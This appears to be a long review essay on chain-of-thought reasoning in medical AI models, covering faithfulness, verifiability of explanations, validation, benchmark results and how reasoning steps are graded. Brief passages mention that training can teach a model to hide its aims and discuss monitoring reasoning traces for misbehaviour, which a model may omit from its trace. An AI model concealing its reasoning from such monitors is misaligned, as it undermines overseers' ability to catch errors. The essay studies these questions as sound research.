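Barez and colleagues accept much of this reply. They agree that chains of thought may be more faithful on hard tasks, and conclude that researchers should test faithfulness task by task. They add that extra text may help partly by giving the model more computation, whatever the text says. Some specially trained models improve when they write meaningless filler tokens. But Wei and colleagues found that writing dots did not help with arithmetic, so extra computation can't be the whole explanation.

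### Other objections

A doctor may find a good explanation useful even if the model got its answer another way. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then justifies it with textbook medicine. They grant that the justification helps the doctor verify the diagnosis, but warn that it encourages too much trust in the model and can hide systematic errors. Both points are right, because the textbook reasons may be correct for this patient without revealing that the model will fail on the next one, who resembles the training cases only on the surface.

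Another objection is that people also invent reasons after the fact, so it is unreasonable to expect faithfulness from a machine. The paper gives three answers. The first is that we can check people's accounts against documents, but this is weaker in medicine, where a clinician can also check a model's statements against the patient's record. The second, and strongest, is that training can teach a model to hide its aims. The third is that we can inspect a model's activations but not a doctor's thoughts, though the paper acknowledges that the tools for this do not yet scale to the largest models.

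There is also direct evidence that explanations carry some information about the model. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had other models predict how a model would behave, with and without seeing its explanations. For the best-performing models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions, though most stayed wrong. The team reached the same conclusion with reasoning traces.

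### What follows for medicine

Being able to read a medical model's reasoning steps is not, by itself, evidence that they produced its answer. A paper that calls a diagnostic system explainable because it prints its reasoning has left out the necessary test of whether that reasoning produced the diagnosis. That test matters most when someone uses the steps to find the cause of an error, or to rule out that a patient's ethnicity or a colleague's guess influenced the result. It matters less to a doctor who checks every statement independently.

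Boppana and colleagues' main results pool all 57 MMLU subjects without separating out medicine, so they do not show how often medical chains are unfaithful. Most MedQA questions are easy for R1, and the difficulty results suggest that on a classic presentation its trace may contribute as little to the answer as it did on "New World Order". R1 may depend more on its steps when it has to calculate a dose or reconcile conflicting test results over several days. Researchers could test this by running the same probes on familiar and difficult clinical cases.

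## Two views on which faithfulness is not the main issue

A doctor can often check a drug dose without knowing how a model arrived at it, so some researchers conclude that reasoning text can be useful even when it doesn't accurately describe the model's computation. Others doubt that any explanation can justify a decision about an individual patient, and want to rely on rigorous testing instead.

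### Text that a reader can check

In a hypothetical case, an 84-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation needs apixaban, a drug that prevents clots. A model recommends the reduced dose of 2.5 mg twice a day and writes that she is over 80 and weighs 52 kg. The drug's US label calls for the reduced dose when at least two of three conditions hold: the patient is 80 or older, weighs 60 kg or less, or has a creatinine level (a blood measure of kidney function) of 1.5 mg/dL or more. The doctor finds in the chart that the woman weighs 62 kg and has normal creatinine. Only one condition holds, so she should get the full dose of 5 mg twice a day. The doctor has caught the error in a minute, without needing to know whether the model used the wrong weight or copied the dose from an old discharge letter.

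Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, developed this idea into a general theory. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's recommendation. For a single decision, they consider faithfulness "largely irrelevant". Their main example is a maze. Finding a way through can take a long search, but if an AI highlights a path, a person can quickly check that it reaches the exit, however the AI found it.

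Fok and Weld listed 29 results from experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice and explanations. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, including the one on treating sepsis, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they also did when the AI gave only a recommendation and a confidence score. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known, so the pattern fits their theory but does not independently test it.

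They count medicine among the fields where explanations rarely allow verification. But they were mostly thinking of displays that show how much each input contributed to the output. A sentence giving the patient's weight is easier to check, because the doctor can look it up.

A diagnosis is harder to verify than a dose. Fok and Weld describe a second maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest one. A path to one exit doesn't show that the others are farther away, so Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each. Similarly, every fact in an argument for a heart attack can be true while a torn aorta explains the same facts better, so the reader would also need the arguments for the alternatives. And if the model leaves out a step, as R1 did with heparin for the man with leg pain, the reader has no sentence to look up.

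### Decorative, unfaithful and useful

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested whether the written reasoning of 14 models drives their answers to medical questions. They call a chain of thought decorative if it does not causally drive the answer. An unfaithful chain also misdescribes the process that did drive the answer. A decorative chain can still be "post-hoc useful" if it helps a reader check the answer or judge how much to trust it.

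Suppose that in the apixaban case the model misreads the woman's weight as 52 kg. Before writing anything, it combines that weight with her age and settles on 2.5 mg, and then it writes down the same reasoning. The chain is decorative because the model had already chosen the dose, but it is faithful because it accurately describes how the model chose it, wrong weight included. If the model instead copies the dose from the discharge letter and then writes about age and weight, the chain is both decorative and unfaithful. In either case the chain is useful to the doctor because she can look up the weight.

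Researchers disagree about where to draw this line. Even the accurate chain would fail the standard in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, because its written steps had no effect on the conclusion. Xu and colleagues are not entirely consistent. They call their main measure a "faithfulness yardstick" but say in their discussion that their tests identify only decorative chains. They did not test whether the chains mislead readers or help them.

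The chain that leaves out the discharge letter is good enough for checking the dose, but not for finding out why the model keeps recommending outdated doses. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) proposes treating a model's account of its decision as a hypothesis until evidence shows that it is more than a plausible rationalisation. The hospital could remove the letter from the model's input and see whether the recommended dose changes.

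AI safety researchers Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, that an automated monitor reading traces for signs of misbehaviour can be a valuable extra safeguard even though the traces are incomplete. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitoring traces works far better than monitoring only actions and outputs. A hospital could have a program search traces for warning signs, such as a statement that the model guessed a missing blood result. The hospital would learn more from finding a warning sign than from finding none, because a model that can answer without writing out its reasoning may leave the problem out of the trace.

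### When convincing text lowers scrutiny

All this assumes that the reader checks the explanation. Fok and Weld cite studies in which people trusted a recommendation more just because it came with an explanation, in one study regardless of how good the explanation was. People who see the explanation before forming their own view can also become anchored to it. A busy doctor might read "52 kg", find the argument sensible and sign the prescription without checking the patient's weight.

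A rough calculation shows how much accuracy depends on whether the text helps a doctor recognise the model's wrong answers. Suppose the model is right in 93% of cases, as R1 was on 100 exam questions, and a doctor working alone is right in 80%. If she recognises every wrong answer and solves those cases at her usual rate, together they get 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.8, or 98.6%. If she recognises half of the wrong answers and accepts the rest, they get 95.8%. If the text always convinces her, they get 93%, the same as the model alone. These figures are optimistic, because the cases the model gets wrong are probably hard for her too.

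She may also reject right answers because of a faulty step in the reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers to school math problems often came with invalid reasoning traces, especially on harder problems. If she rejected one in twenty of the model's right answers for this reason, and then solved those cases at her usual 80% accuracy, the pair's accuracy would fall by about 0.9 percentage points.

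A doctor who reads the chain of thought should be compared with one who sees only the model's answer. To check the apixaban dose, the second doctor would have to look up the weight and apply the rule herself. If reading the chain makes a doctor skip that work, she may catch fewer errors with it than without it. Experiments with human readers can measure this, and the case that the chain is useful depends on their results.

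Better design might reduce the problem. Fok and Weld discuss systems that present evidence for and against several options without recommending one, so the doctor has to weigh the options herself. This takes more time and effort. Such a system would also do little for patients who lack the knowledge to judge the evidence.

### Testing instead of explaining

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in The Lancet Digital Health in 2021 that current explainable AI methods offered health care a "false hope". Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, reports that they instead propose validating systems thoroughly in as many different populations as possible. The tests should show that patients' outcomes improve and that no system disproportionately affects marginalised groups. On this view, a clinician can rely on a validated system without an explanation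 of each output.

The comparison with drugs supports their case. Doctors use many drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because randomised trials have shown that they work. For example, trials show that paracetamol relieves pain and fever, but researchers still debate how.

Ghassemi and her co-authors wrote before reasoning models existed, when an explanation was often a heat map, an image that marks in red the areas that mattered most to the model. A heat map of a lung scan shows where the model found something important but not what it found. Holm writes that clinicians tend to assume it was whatever they themselves consider important in that area. Reasoning text can reduce this guesswork by naming the feature. But Holm also reports the criticism that explanations made after the fact may not give the actual reasons for an output. This does not automatically apply to a chain of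 thought, which comes before the answer, but it does apply when the model has settled on its answer before writing the steps.

The three authors did not reject all uses of explanations. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Ghassemi, says explanations should be used "to audit and monitor these systems" for flaws and biases. This use depends on faithfulness, unlike checking a dose.

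### Replies to the drug comparison

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) object that Ghassemi and her co-authors generalise from images. A single pixel has no medical meaning, but a clinician can judge whether a glucose value or a body mass index makes sense as a reason for a prediction. She might distrust a prediction if the explanation shows that the system treated a worrying blood result as harmless. Cinà and colleagues mostly discuss older explanation methods, but chains of thought often cite such values too.

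They also call the choice between testing and explaining a false dichotomy. Developers can do both, and an explanation might expose a clinically implausible model before anyone pays for a trial. This is a good reason to keep working on explanations, but it doesn't show that a clinician needs one for each patient.

They reply to the argument about drugs that medicine already demands more understanding of some tools than of others. For example, only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because the operator has to control the ways the machine can fail. But the operator needs to understand the machine in general and doesn't get an explanation of each image. The example therefore supports training clinicians in a model's known weaknesses more than reading a chain of thought for every case.

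Their point about changing conditions weakens the comparison more. A model can become less reliable when its input data change, for instance if a hospital adopts a new record system. A company can also replace the model behind an online service, whereas a tablet keeps the same formula after its trial. Trials are slow and expensive, so doctors may be using a different model from the one the researchers tested by the time the results appear.

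Holm objects that accuracy alone is not enough when doctor and patient decide together. In an example he takes from Bjerring and Busch, an AI system ranks treatments for a patient with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. The doctor can say that the system is accurate and list the side effects, but can't say why the system ranked this option above the others. A written chain of thought would give the doctor reasons to discuss. If it is unfaithful, the doctor can still check those reasons and offer them as medical arguments, but should not present them as the system's. Holm accepts that validation can be enough for some other decisions.

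### Average results and the individual patient

Average results don't show a clinician which case is wrong, and this is the most serious problem with relying on validation alone. Suppose a trial finds that a model makes the right diagnosis in 95% of patients. A doctor can expect about ten errors in her next 200 patients, but she can't tell from the trial which ten. The 95% average could also combine 77% accuracy in a group that makes up a tenth of patients with 97% accuracy in the rest. Testing in diverse populations would reveal the weaker group, but not which of its patients had received a wrong diagnosis.

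Doctors face a similar difficulty with drugs, because a trial does not identify every patient who will fail to respond. But a doctor who prescribes a blood-pressure tablet can measure the pressure a few weeks later and change the drug. A missed blood clot may cause no further warning signs until the patient collapses. Fok and Weld add that always trusting whichever of the doctor and the AI has the better record can't make the pair more accurate than the better of the two.

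Supporters of validation can answer that a confidence score, or a second model that disagrees, could warn a doctor about a doubtful answer in a particular case without an explanation. Researchers can test how well either method works. So the objection shows that clinicians need information about the individual case, but not that reasoning text is the best source of it.

### The factual questions in dispute

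Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much a patient is owed by way of reasons. The rest turns on questions that experiments can answer:

1. Does writing out the reasoning make medical answers more accurate? If so, there is a case for it even if nobody reads it.
2. Are the steps medically correct and consistent, including when the answer is right? Frequent errors would make checking slow and lead readers to reject good answers.
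3. Do the steps drive the answer? Anyone who uses a chain to find the cause of a mistake needs them to.
4. Does the text reveal what swayed the model, such as a colleague's guess in the referral letter? A monitor that reads only the text can't catch an influence that the model leaves out.
5. Does explicit reasoning reduce bias between groups of patients, or does the model reach the same unequal decisions with better-sounding reasons?
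6. Do clinicians and patients catch more errors with the reasoning than with the answer alone?
7. Do high scores on medical exams predict good results with real patients? If they don't, a hospital that wants validation has to wait for clinical trials.

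## Does writing out the reasoning make medical answers more accurate?

Researchers can measure the effect of written reasoning in two ways. They can ask one model the same questions twice, first requesting steps and then only the answer, or they can compare a model trained to reason with a similar model that wasn't. These comparisons can give opposite results, even on the same hospital notes.

### Asking for steps on clinical notes

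The biggest study of step-by-step prompting in medicine is *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, from September 2025. It tested 95 models on 87 tasks built from real patient records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. The tasks included making a diagnosis, extracting events from a note, assigning codes, answering questions and writing summaries. Each model did every task twice. One prompt asked for only the final answer in a fixed format, and the other asked for a step-by-step analysis first.

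Asking models to reason step by step lowered the overall scores of 82 of the 95 models. GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7 out of 100, DeepSeek-R1 from 44.2 to 42.1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 44.8 to 43.3. No model gained more than 2.2 points. The team tried five wordings of the request on four of the models, and each of the four still lost 5% to 7% of its score on average, so one badly chosen wording doesn't explain the result.

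These scores average accuracy on classification tasks, a measure of missed and false items on extraction tasks, and word overlap with a reference text for summaries and open questions. A correct answer can lose points on word overlap if its wording differs from the reference.

The team also reported that stronger models lost less accuracy with the step-by-step prompt. It sorted the models into fifths by their scores without that prompt and gave each group's average loss as a percentage of those scores. The last column below shows each group's average loss in points, calculated from the study's list of individual models.

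| Models, by score without steps | Loss as a share of the score | Loss in points (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest fifth | 5.8% | 2.4 |
| Second fifth | 6.7% | 2.6 |
| Middle fifth | 7.2% | 2.4 |
| Fourth fifth | 8.6% | 2.4 |
| Weakest fifth | 9.9% | 1.7 |

The strong models lost at least as many points as the weak ones. The weak models lost a larger share of their scores only because they started lower. So the study gives little reason to expect the loss to disappear as models improve.

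The team used OpenAI's o3 to check four models' reasoning chains for errors on three difficult tasks, one on predicting whether a patient would die and two on diagnosis. It looked for hallucination (a claim that neither the record nor medical knowledge supports), omission (leaving out an important fact from the record) and incompleteness (reasoning that breaks off or doesn't justify the answer). Hallucinations appeared in 7.7% of GPT-4o's chains and in 23% to 28% of the other three models' chains. Omission and incompleteness were rare, at 3% or less, except in Me-LLaMA-70B, a medical model trained mainly on question answering. Important facts were missing from 88% of its chains, and 97% were incomplete.

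A clinician reviewed a sample of 200 and agreed with at least 97% of the errors that o3 had flagged. This is good evidence that the flagged errors were real, but it doesn't show how many o3 missed. It is also unclear how many of these errors lowered the models' scores, because the answer-only outputs contained no steps to grade for comparison.

### Why notes and exam questions can differ

Suppose a note says "DVT 2019, plt 85" (a deep vein thrombosis in 2019 and a low platelet count), and the task is to list the patient's current problems. A model that answers directly has to pick out the low platelet count and leave out the old clot. A model that writes out its steps might begin with "the patient has a deep vein thrombosis" and base its answer on that. When a task is mostly reading, each extra sentence is another chance to misstate the record. The clinician who reviewed the reasoning chains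 found this kind of mistake, in which the model described a past condition as current.

Exam questions are different because the question writers have already picked out most of the relevant facts. The hard part is often connecting those facts, such as linking a symptom to a disease, the disease to a drug, and the drug to its side effect. Writing out the steps can help with that.

Some of the study's other results fit this explanation. Chains that ended in wrong answers contained more numbers, units and abbreviations such as "plt". Losses tended to be smaller when chains mentioned more of the medical concepts in the note. But notes full of numbers and abbreviations may be harder, so these correlations don't prove that the steps caused the errors.

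The response format may also have contributed to the drop in accuracy. The step-by-step prompt puts the analysis and the answer in one response, and a program has to find the answer in it. For one analysis, the team kept only models that gave a valid response more than 90% of the time, which implies that some models did not. Part of those models' drop may come from answers that the program couldn't read.

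Step-by-step prompting also doesn't reliably improve exam results. The study cites two earlier papers from 2024 in which it did not consistently help general models answer medical questions. The large gains on exams come mostly from training.

### The same notes with trained reasoning

The 95-model study also tested eight of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with their built-in reasoning mode on and off. With the answer-only prompt, all eight scored about 2 to 6 points higher with the mode on. The 8-billion-parameter model, for example, scored 40.0 with reasoning and 33.9 without. Built-in reasoning therefore raised scores on the same notes where asking models to write out steps usually lowered them.

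R1 normally writes its trace even when the prompt asks for only an answer, so its loss of 2.1 points probably comes from adding a second set of steps to the response, and is not evidence that R1 would do better without its trace. The 86.3% figure is a good reason not to add "think step by step" to a prompt about clinical notes, but it is little help in deciding whether a hospital should choose a reasoning model.

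Learning to imitate a reasoning model did not bring the same benefit. The 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored 39.8 on the notes, while Llama 3.3, an ordinary model of the same size, scored 39.9. At 8 billion parameters, the distilled model scored about 28 and an ordinary Llama about 29. The full R1 scored 44.2. R1's training examples included very little medicine, which may be why imitating its reasoning added so little here.

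### Training on checkable medical problems

Several teams have therefore trained models to reason about medical questions. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, started with 192,000 multiple-choice exam questions. They removed those that three small models all answered correctly, along with any that were short or ambiguous. GPT-4o rewrote the rest as open-ended questions, so that a model could not guess from a list of options. This left 40,000 problems, each with one correct answer.

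Medical answers are harder to check than mathematical ones because a disease can have several names, so the team had GPT-4o judge whether each answer matched the key. In a hand-checked sample of 200, GPT-4o was right about 95% of the time, while a program that looked for the exact words was right 70% to 75% of the time.

In the first of two training stages, GPT-4o wrote a chain of thought and an answer to each problem. If the answer was wrong, it tried again using a randomly chosen tactic, such as exploring a new path, returning to an earlier step or correcting its last attempt. Once it reached the right answer, it merged all its attempts into one smooth text with words such as "hmm" and "wait". Llama 3.1 models then learned to imitate about 20,000 of these texts. The second stage was reinforcement learning on the other 20,000 problems. A correct answer received a reward of 1, a wrong answer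 0.1, and a response with no reasoning before the answer 0. As with R1, no reward depended on whether the reasoning steps were true.

Liu and colleagues used a similar training method for Fleming-R1 in September 2025. They added questions built from a network of more than 100,000 medical concepts that a program had collected from Wikipedia, with extra weight on rare diseases and drugs. After the practice chains, the model went through two rounds of reinforcement learning, the second concentrating on questions it kept getting wrong. The 32-billion-parameter version skipped the practice chains because its starting model, Qwen3, could already reason.

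| Model | Starting model | Average score, before and after | MedQA, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1 8B (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | 55.4 → 63.9 | 58.7 → 72.6 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 70B (2024) | Llama 3.1 70B | 70.3 → 73.4 | 78.4 → 83.3 |
| Fleming-R1 7B (2025) | Qwen2.5 7B | 55.4 → 63.4 | 59.9 → 75.1 |
| Fleming-R1 32B (2025) | Qwen3 32B | 72.9 → 75.4 | 87.0 → 89.3 |

The two teams averaged over different sets of tests, so the averages are comparable only within a row. The small models gained about 8 points, and the larger ones about 3.

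### How much of the gain comes from reasoning

A model that trains on 40,000 medical problems also learns medicine, and it could improve for that reason alone. Chen and colleagues tested this by training versions of the 8B model on the same problems with a long chain, a simple chain or no chain at all. Their MedQA scores, starting from 58.7%, were:

| What the model learned to write | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
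|---|---|---|
| Answer without a chain | 65.2% | 66.4% |
| Simple chain | 66.6% | 68.7% |
| Long chain, with corrections | 69.0% | 72.6% |

On MedQA, the no-chain version gained 7.7 points and the long-chain version gained 13.9, so a little under half of the improvement came from the reasoning. Across all the tests in this experiment, about half did. Reinforcement learning also helped more when the model wrote more. The average gain from it across tests was 1.1 points for outputs of about 82 tokens, 2.6 points for 281 tokens and 3.6 points for 712 tokens.

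This is the best evidence here that learning to write out reasoning improves answers to medical exam questions, because the versions compared shared a starting model and a set of problems. But it comes from one small 2024 model. Fleming-R1 had no comparable version without chain-of-thought, so the gains from reasoning can't be separated from the gains from new medical knowledge.

The benefit is less dependable on questions that don't come from exams. One of Fleming-R1's nine tests, JMED, uses questions based on consultations at a Chinese online hospital, with 21 options each. The 7B model's score on JMED rose from 59.2% to 59.6% and the 32B model's fell from 69.3% to 68.7%, while both models improved on every exam-based test.

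Ren and colleagues retested several medical reasoning models against their starting models, using a set of mostly exam-style tests and MR-Bench, which they built from 1,000 US hospital admissions. In MR-Bench, a model reads a patient's diagnoses and history and picks the missing drugs or the right procedures from eight options. The 7B version of HuatuoGPT-o1, built on Qwen2.5, improved on its starting model by 6.9% on the first set but only 1.5% on the hospital cases. Another reasoning model, m1-7B, did 9.6% better than its starting model on the first set but 3.2% worse on the hospital cases.

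The 8B version of HuatuoGPT-o1, built on Llama, did the opposite. It improved by 12.4% on the first set and 31.1% on the hospital cases. Its starting model had scored only 28.5% on those cases, which left a lot of room to improve, and training raised the score to only 37.3%. The 7B version scored 41.0%. Both were behind Qwen3-8B, a general model with no extra medical training, which scored 43.6%. A hospital choosing a small model may therefore do better with a newer general one than with an older one trained in medical reasoning.

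### The full DeepSeek-R1 and the local version

The title of the study by He and colleagues describes a comparison on "complex medical diagnostics", but all 1,000 questions came from MedQA. The full R1 beat the local, distilled 8B version by 34.5 percentage points. The study appeared in April 2026, but the models date from early 2025.

The gap has several causes that the study can't separate. The local model has about 1% as many parameters, it learned by imitation, and the team ran it compressed to about 4 bits per parameter. Warner and colleagues found that compression to 4 bits consistently lowered medical scores, while compression to 8 bits did little harm. The local model also failed to follow the required answer format more often, and the team marked a response wrong if it gave several letters or none.

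The ordinary Llama 3.1 8B scored 58.7% on MedQA in Chen and colleagues' tests, slightly above the distilled "R1" of the same size, which scored 55.0% in another team's tests. This suggests that a small model can write long R1-style traces without answering medical questions any better than a model that doesn't write them. It doesn't show that distillation made the model worse, because the two teams used different questions and settings.

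The local version was faster, though, typically answering in 16 seconds compared with 27 for the full R1, and only 0.2% of its first attempts failed, compared with 4.6%. Giving the models passages from 18 medical textbooks did not close the gap between their scores. The local version's score rose to 56.8%, a statistically insignificant change, and the full R1's fell to 85.6%.

### How much reasoning current models need

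A cleaner test changes only how long a model reasons. In October 2026, Wang, Xue and colleagues ran such a test in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, using saved traces from seven reasoning models, mostly from 2026, including DeepSeek V4 Pro. They cut the traces off at 1,500 tokens and made any model that hadn't finished answer immediately.

One of their tests was MedXpertQA, a set of specialist-level questions. Average scores on it and two others were:

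| Test | Full reasoning | Cut at 1,500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 95.1% | 94.1% |
| MedXpertQA | 48.9% | 47.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 88.3% | 72.9% |

The models needed long chains of reasoning for the science questions, but they got nearly all of the benefit on the medical questions within 1,500 tokens. One likely reason is that medical questions often depend on knowing a fact, and writing more can't supply a fact the model never learned. Still, a one-point drop in accuracy matters more when errors are rare. On MedQA, shortening the chains raised the error rate from 4.9% to 5.9%, an increase of about a fifth.

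These figures don't show that models could skip reasoning altogether, since 1,500 tokens is about two pages of text. The study also tested Jev, a model that picks an option without writing anything. It scored 88.6% on MedQA and 32.2% on MedXpertQA, well below the seven reasoning models. Jev is a different model, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

Small models can also keep most of their accuracy with short reasoning traces if their training prepares them for it. In *MedPsy* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter medical model kept 96.6% of its usual score on seven medical tasks when its trace was limited to 300 tokens, and 99.3% when the limit was 900. A general model of the same size, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, hit the 300-token limit on 99% of questions and needed 1,500 tokens to keep 98.2% of its score. The limit applied only to the trace, so a model could have continued reasoning in its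 response.

Many newer models also let the user set how much they reason. Warner and colleagues found in May 2026 that larger reasoning budgets almost always raised medical scores, but the gains could be small. Raising the effort from medium to high took OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B from 0.577 to 0.587 on their overall measure, which reflects how often a model outscores the others. Reasoning training also generally helped, though not in Ministral, a family of small models from the French company Mistral.

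The same team found that models wrote more on the questions they got wrong, as Moëll and colleagues had found with R1. Larger budgets can still raise scores, because hard questions can lead to both long traces and wrong answers. To test whether length itself does harm, researchers have to vary it on the same questions, as in the effort and cut-off tests. In those tests, extra reasoning on medical questions mostly raised scores slightly, with no clear sign of harm.

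Clinical notes may be an exception. In the 95-model study, the loss from step-by-step prompting grew with the length of the chain, from about 5% to 15% for GPT-4o. The team compared answers with and without steps on the same items, so the difficulty of the items with longer chains can't fully explain the growth. Steps may still do more damage on hard notes, regardless of chain length. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is not a reasoning model. Testing a current model on the same notes at several levels of reasoning effort would show whether it has the same problem.

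## Are the written steps medically correct and consistent?

Training that improves a model's answers doesn't necessarily improve its reasoning. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) reports that distillation made medical models' answers more accurate but their reasoning worse. Researchers have to grade the steps as well as the answers to find out how often the steps are wrong, and they need far more reasoning chains than the seven that Moëll and colleagues analyzed.

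### How researchers grade the steps

In one method, a grader reads each step and marks it right or wrong. *MedPRMBench* (2026) counts a step as wrong if it contains a false medical fact or flawed clinical logic, contradicts the description of the patient, or skips something it depends on.

Another method measures omissions. Experts list the steps a question requires, and the grader counts how many appear in the model's chain.

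The two methods can give very different scores. In the angioedema example, suppose the experts list four steps: swelling without hives or itching suggests a cause other than allergy, ACE inhibitors can cause it, they do so through bradykinin, and the man's other drugs are less likely causes. The model writes the first two steps and then attributes the swelling to histamine. Two of its three steps are true (67%), and it covers two of the four expert steps (50%). If it had written only that ACE inhibitors can cause the swelling, it would have scored 100% for truth and 25% for coverage.

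Some teams score the written steps on a points scale. In *Clinical Evaluation of the Clinical Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, four kidney specialists scored each of nine reasoning stages 0, 1 or 2, without knowing which model had written the text.

Clinicians often disagree about such scores. In *ClinicRealm*, five clinicians scored the reasoning behind predictions of hospital deaths and readmissions. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), ranged from 0.26 to 0.79 depending on the task and the aspect of the reasoning they were scoring.

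Grading by hand is also slow, so most large studies use a language model as the judge and check a sample of its verdicts against human verdicts. Percentage agreement can make a judge look better than it is. If 95% of steps are right, a judge that approves every step agrees with clinicians 95% of the time but catches no errors. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) cites an audit of 21 judge models in which raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than agreement corrected for chance.

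### True steps and missing steps in MedR-Bench

*Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies to measure both truth and coverage. Its benchmark, MedR-Bench, uses 1,453 case reports published in journals after July 2024, so that the models would be less likely to have seen them in training. GPT-4o turned each report into a patient summary, a list of reasoning steps from the report's discussion, and a final diagnosis or treatment.

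A second system, also based on GPT-4o, graded the models' reasoning. It discarded steps that were repetitive or added nothing. For each remaining step, it searched the web, summarised the top three pages and decided whether the step agreed with them. It then checked how many of the case report's steps the model had covered.

The preprint of March 2025, which preceded the version in Nature Communications, gives these results for the 957 diagnosis cases when the models had all the test results:

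| Model and text graded | Correct diagnoses | True steps | Case-report steps covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, response | 89.8% | 95.0% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, trace | 89.8% | 96.3% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 86.8% | 98.2% | 83.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 85.1% | 84.0% | 80.0% |
| Baichuan-M1 14B | 84.4% | 96.8% | 75.1% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 83.9% | 94.9% | 75.4% |

Although 95% of the steps were true, about a third of eight-step responses would contain at least one false step if errors were independent. Errors probably cluster in the harder cases, which would make the actual share lower.

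R1's response left out many steps that its trace contained. The two were about equally truthful, but the trace covered 91% of the case report's steps and the response only 78%. A doctor who sees only the response therefore misses some of the relevant reasoning.

True steps did not guarantee a good decision. On the 496 treatment cases, about 95% of the steps in R1's responses were true, but only 30.5% of its treatment plans matched the case report. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because a patient can have more than one reasonable treatment, and GPT-4o judged only 84 of 100 sampled plans correctly. Conversely, QwQ-32B wrote the most false steps on the diagnosis cases but got slightly more diagnoses right than o3-mini, though the difference is small enough to be chance.

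Four people also checked samples of the system's verdicts on the steps and found that 99% of the verdicts on truth and 90% of those on coverage were correct. The 99% figure is weak evidence that the system detects errors well. If 95% of steps are true, a sample of 100 contains only about five false ones, which is too few to measure how often the system catches them.

### Which steps go missing

Coverage depends heavily on the reference reasoning used for comparison. In *MedCaseReasoning* (2025), which also used case reports, R1 covered only 64.2% of the reasoning in the reports. The models' traces typically left out alternative diagnoses or the findings that rule out common ones. Models that wrote longer traces scored higher on this measure (a correlation of 0.79 across a handful of models), although R1's traces tend to be longer when its answer is wrong.

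An average also doesn't show how much each missing step matters. Jiang and colleagues describe a study by Ismail and colleagues in which clinicians wrote five difficult scenarios with 184 weighted criteria. The models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of the safety-critical ones. A chain of thought that covers 80% of the expected steps could still omit the one showing that the patient needs intensive care.

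### Can a model judge replace clinicians?

In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested the step-by-step reasoning of twelve models on MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 difficult questions from ten public datasets. Two physicians wrote out the reasoning steps for each question, and a third settled disagreements.

Medical experts estimated what share of the necessary steps each model's reasoning included. GPT-4o-mini made the same estimate twice, once with access to the physicians' steps and once without.

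| | Experts | Judge with physicians' steps | Judge without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of the 12 models | 0.45 to 0.76 | 0.48 to 0.77 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Correlation with experts' scores | n/a | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.01 to 0.27 |
| Agreement with experts' ranking of models (Kendall's tau) | n/a | 0.88 | 0.06 |

Without the physicians' steps, the judge gave every model high marks, and its ranking of the models was almost unrelated to the experts'. So when a paper reports that a model judge found the reasoning sound, it matters what the judge could compare it with. MedR-Bench's system could at least consult web pages and case reports.

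With the steps, the judge took 52 minutes and cost 80 cents, while the experts took about 62 hours. But experts rejected about 15% of what it had marked as correct. In one case, it gave credit for an idea that the model had raised and then dropped.

Reasoning scores were also a poor guide to accuracy. MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, got the experts' highest reasoning score, 0.76, but answered only 38% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 scored lower for reasoning and answered 69% correctly. Zhou and colleagues explain that some wrong answers came with partly valid reasoning and some right answers with flawed reasoning. Their formula also doesn't penalize false statements, so a chain that includes every expert step can earn full marks even if it also includes several wrong ones.

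### Reasoning early in a case

A differential diagnosis is the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Doctors draw it up before most test results arrive, and models seem to do worse at this stage.

*Systematic evaluation of the DeepSeek large language model for clinical diagnostic reasoning* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a February 2025 version of DeepSeek on 29 cases from the Merck Manual, a medical reference work. The model scored 97.7% on final diagnoses but 73.0% on differential diagnoses. In one case, a two-year-old had a cough and trouble breathing. DeepSeek recognised that the child had inhaled an object but concluded it was in the right lung, where such objects most often lodge, and overlooked the wheezing on the left.

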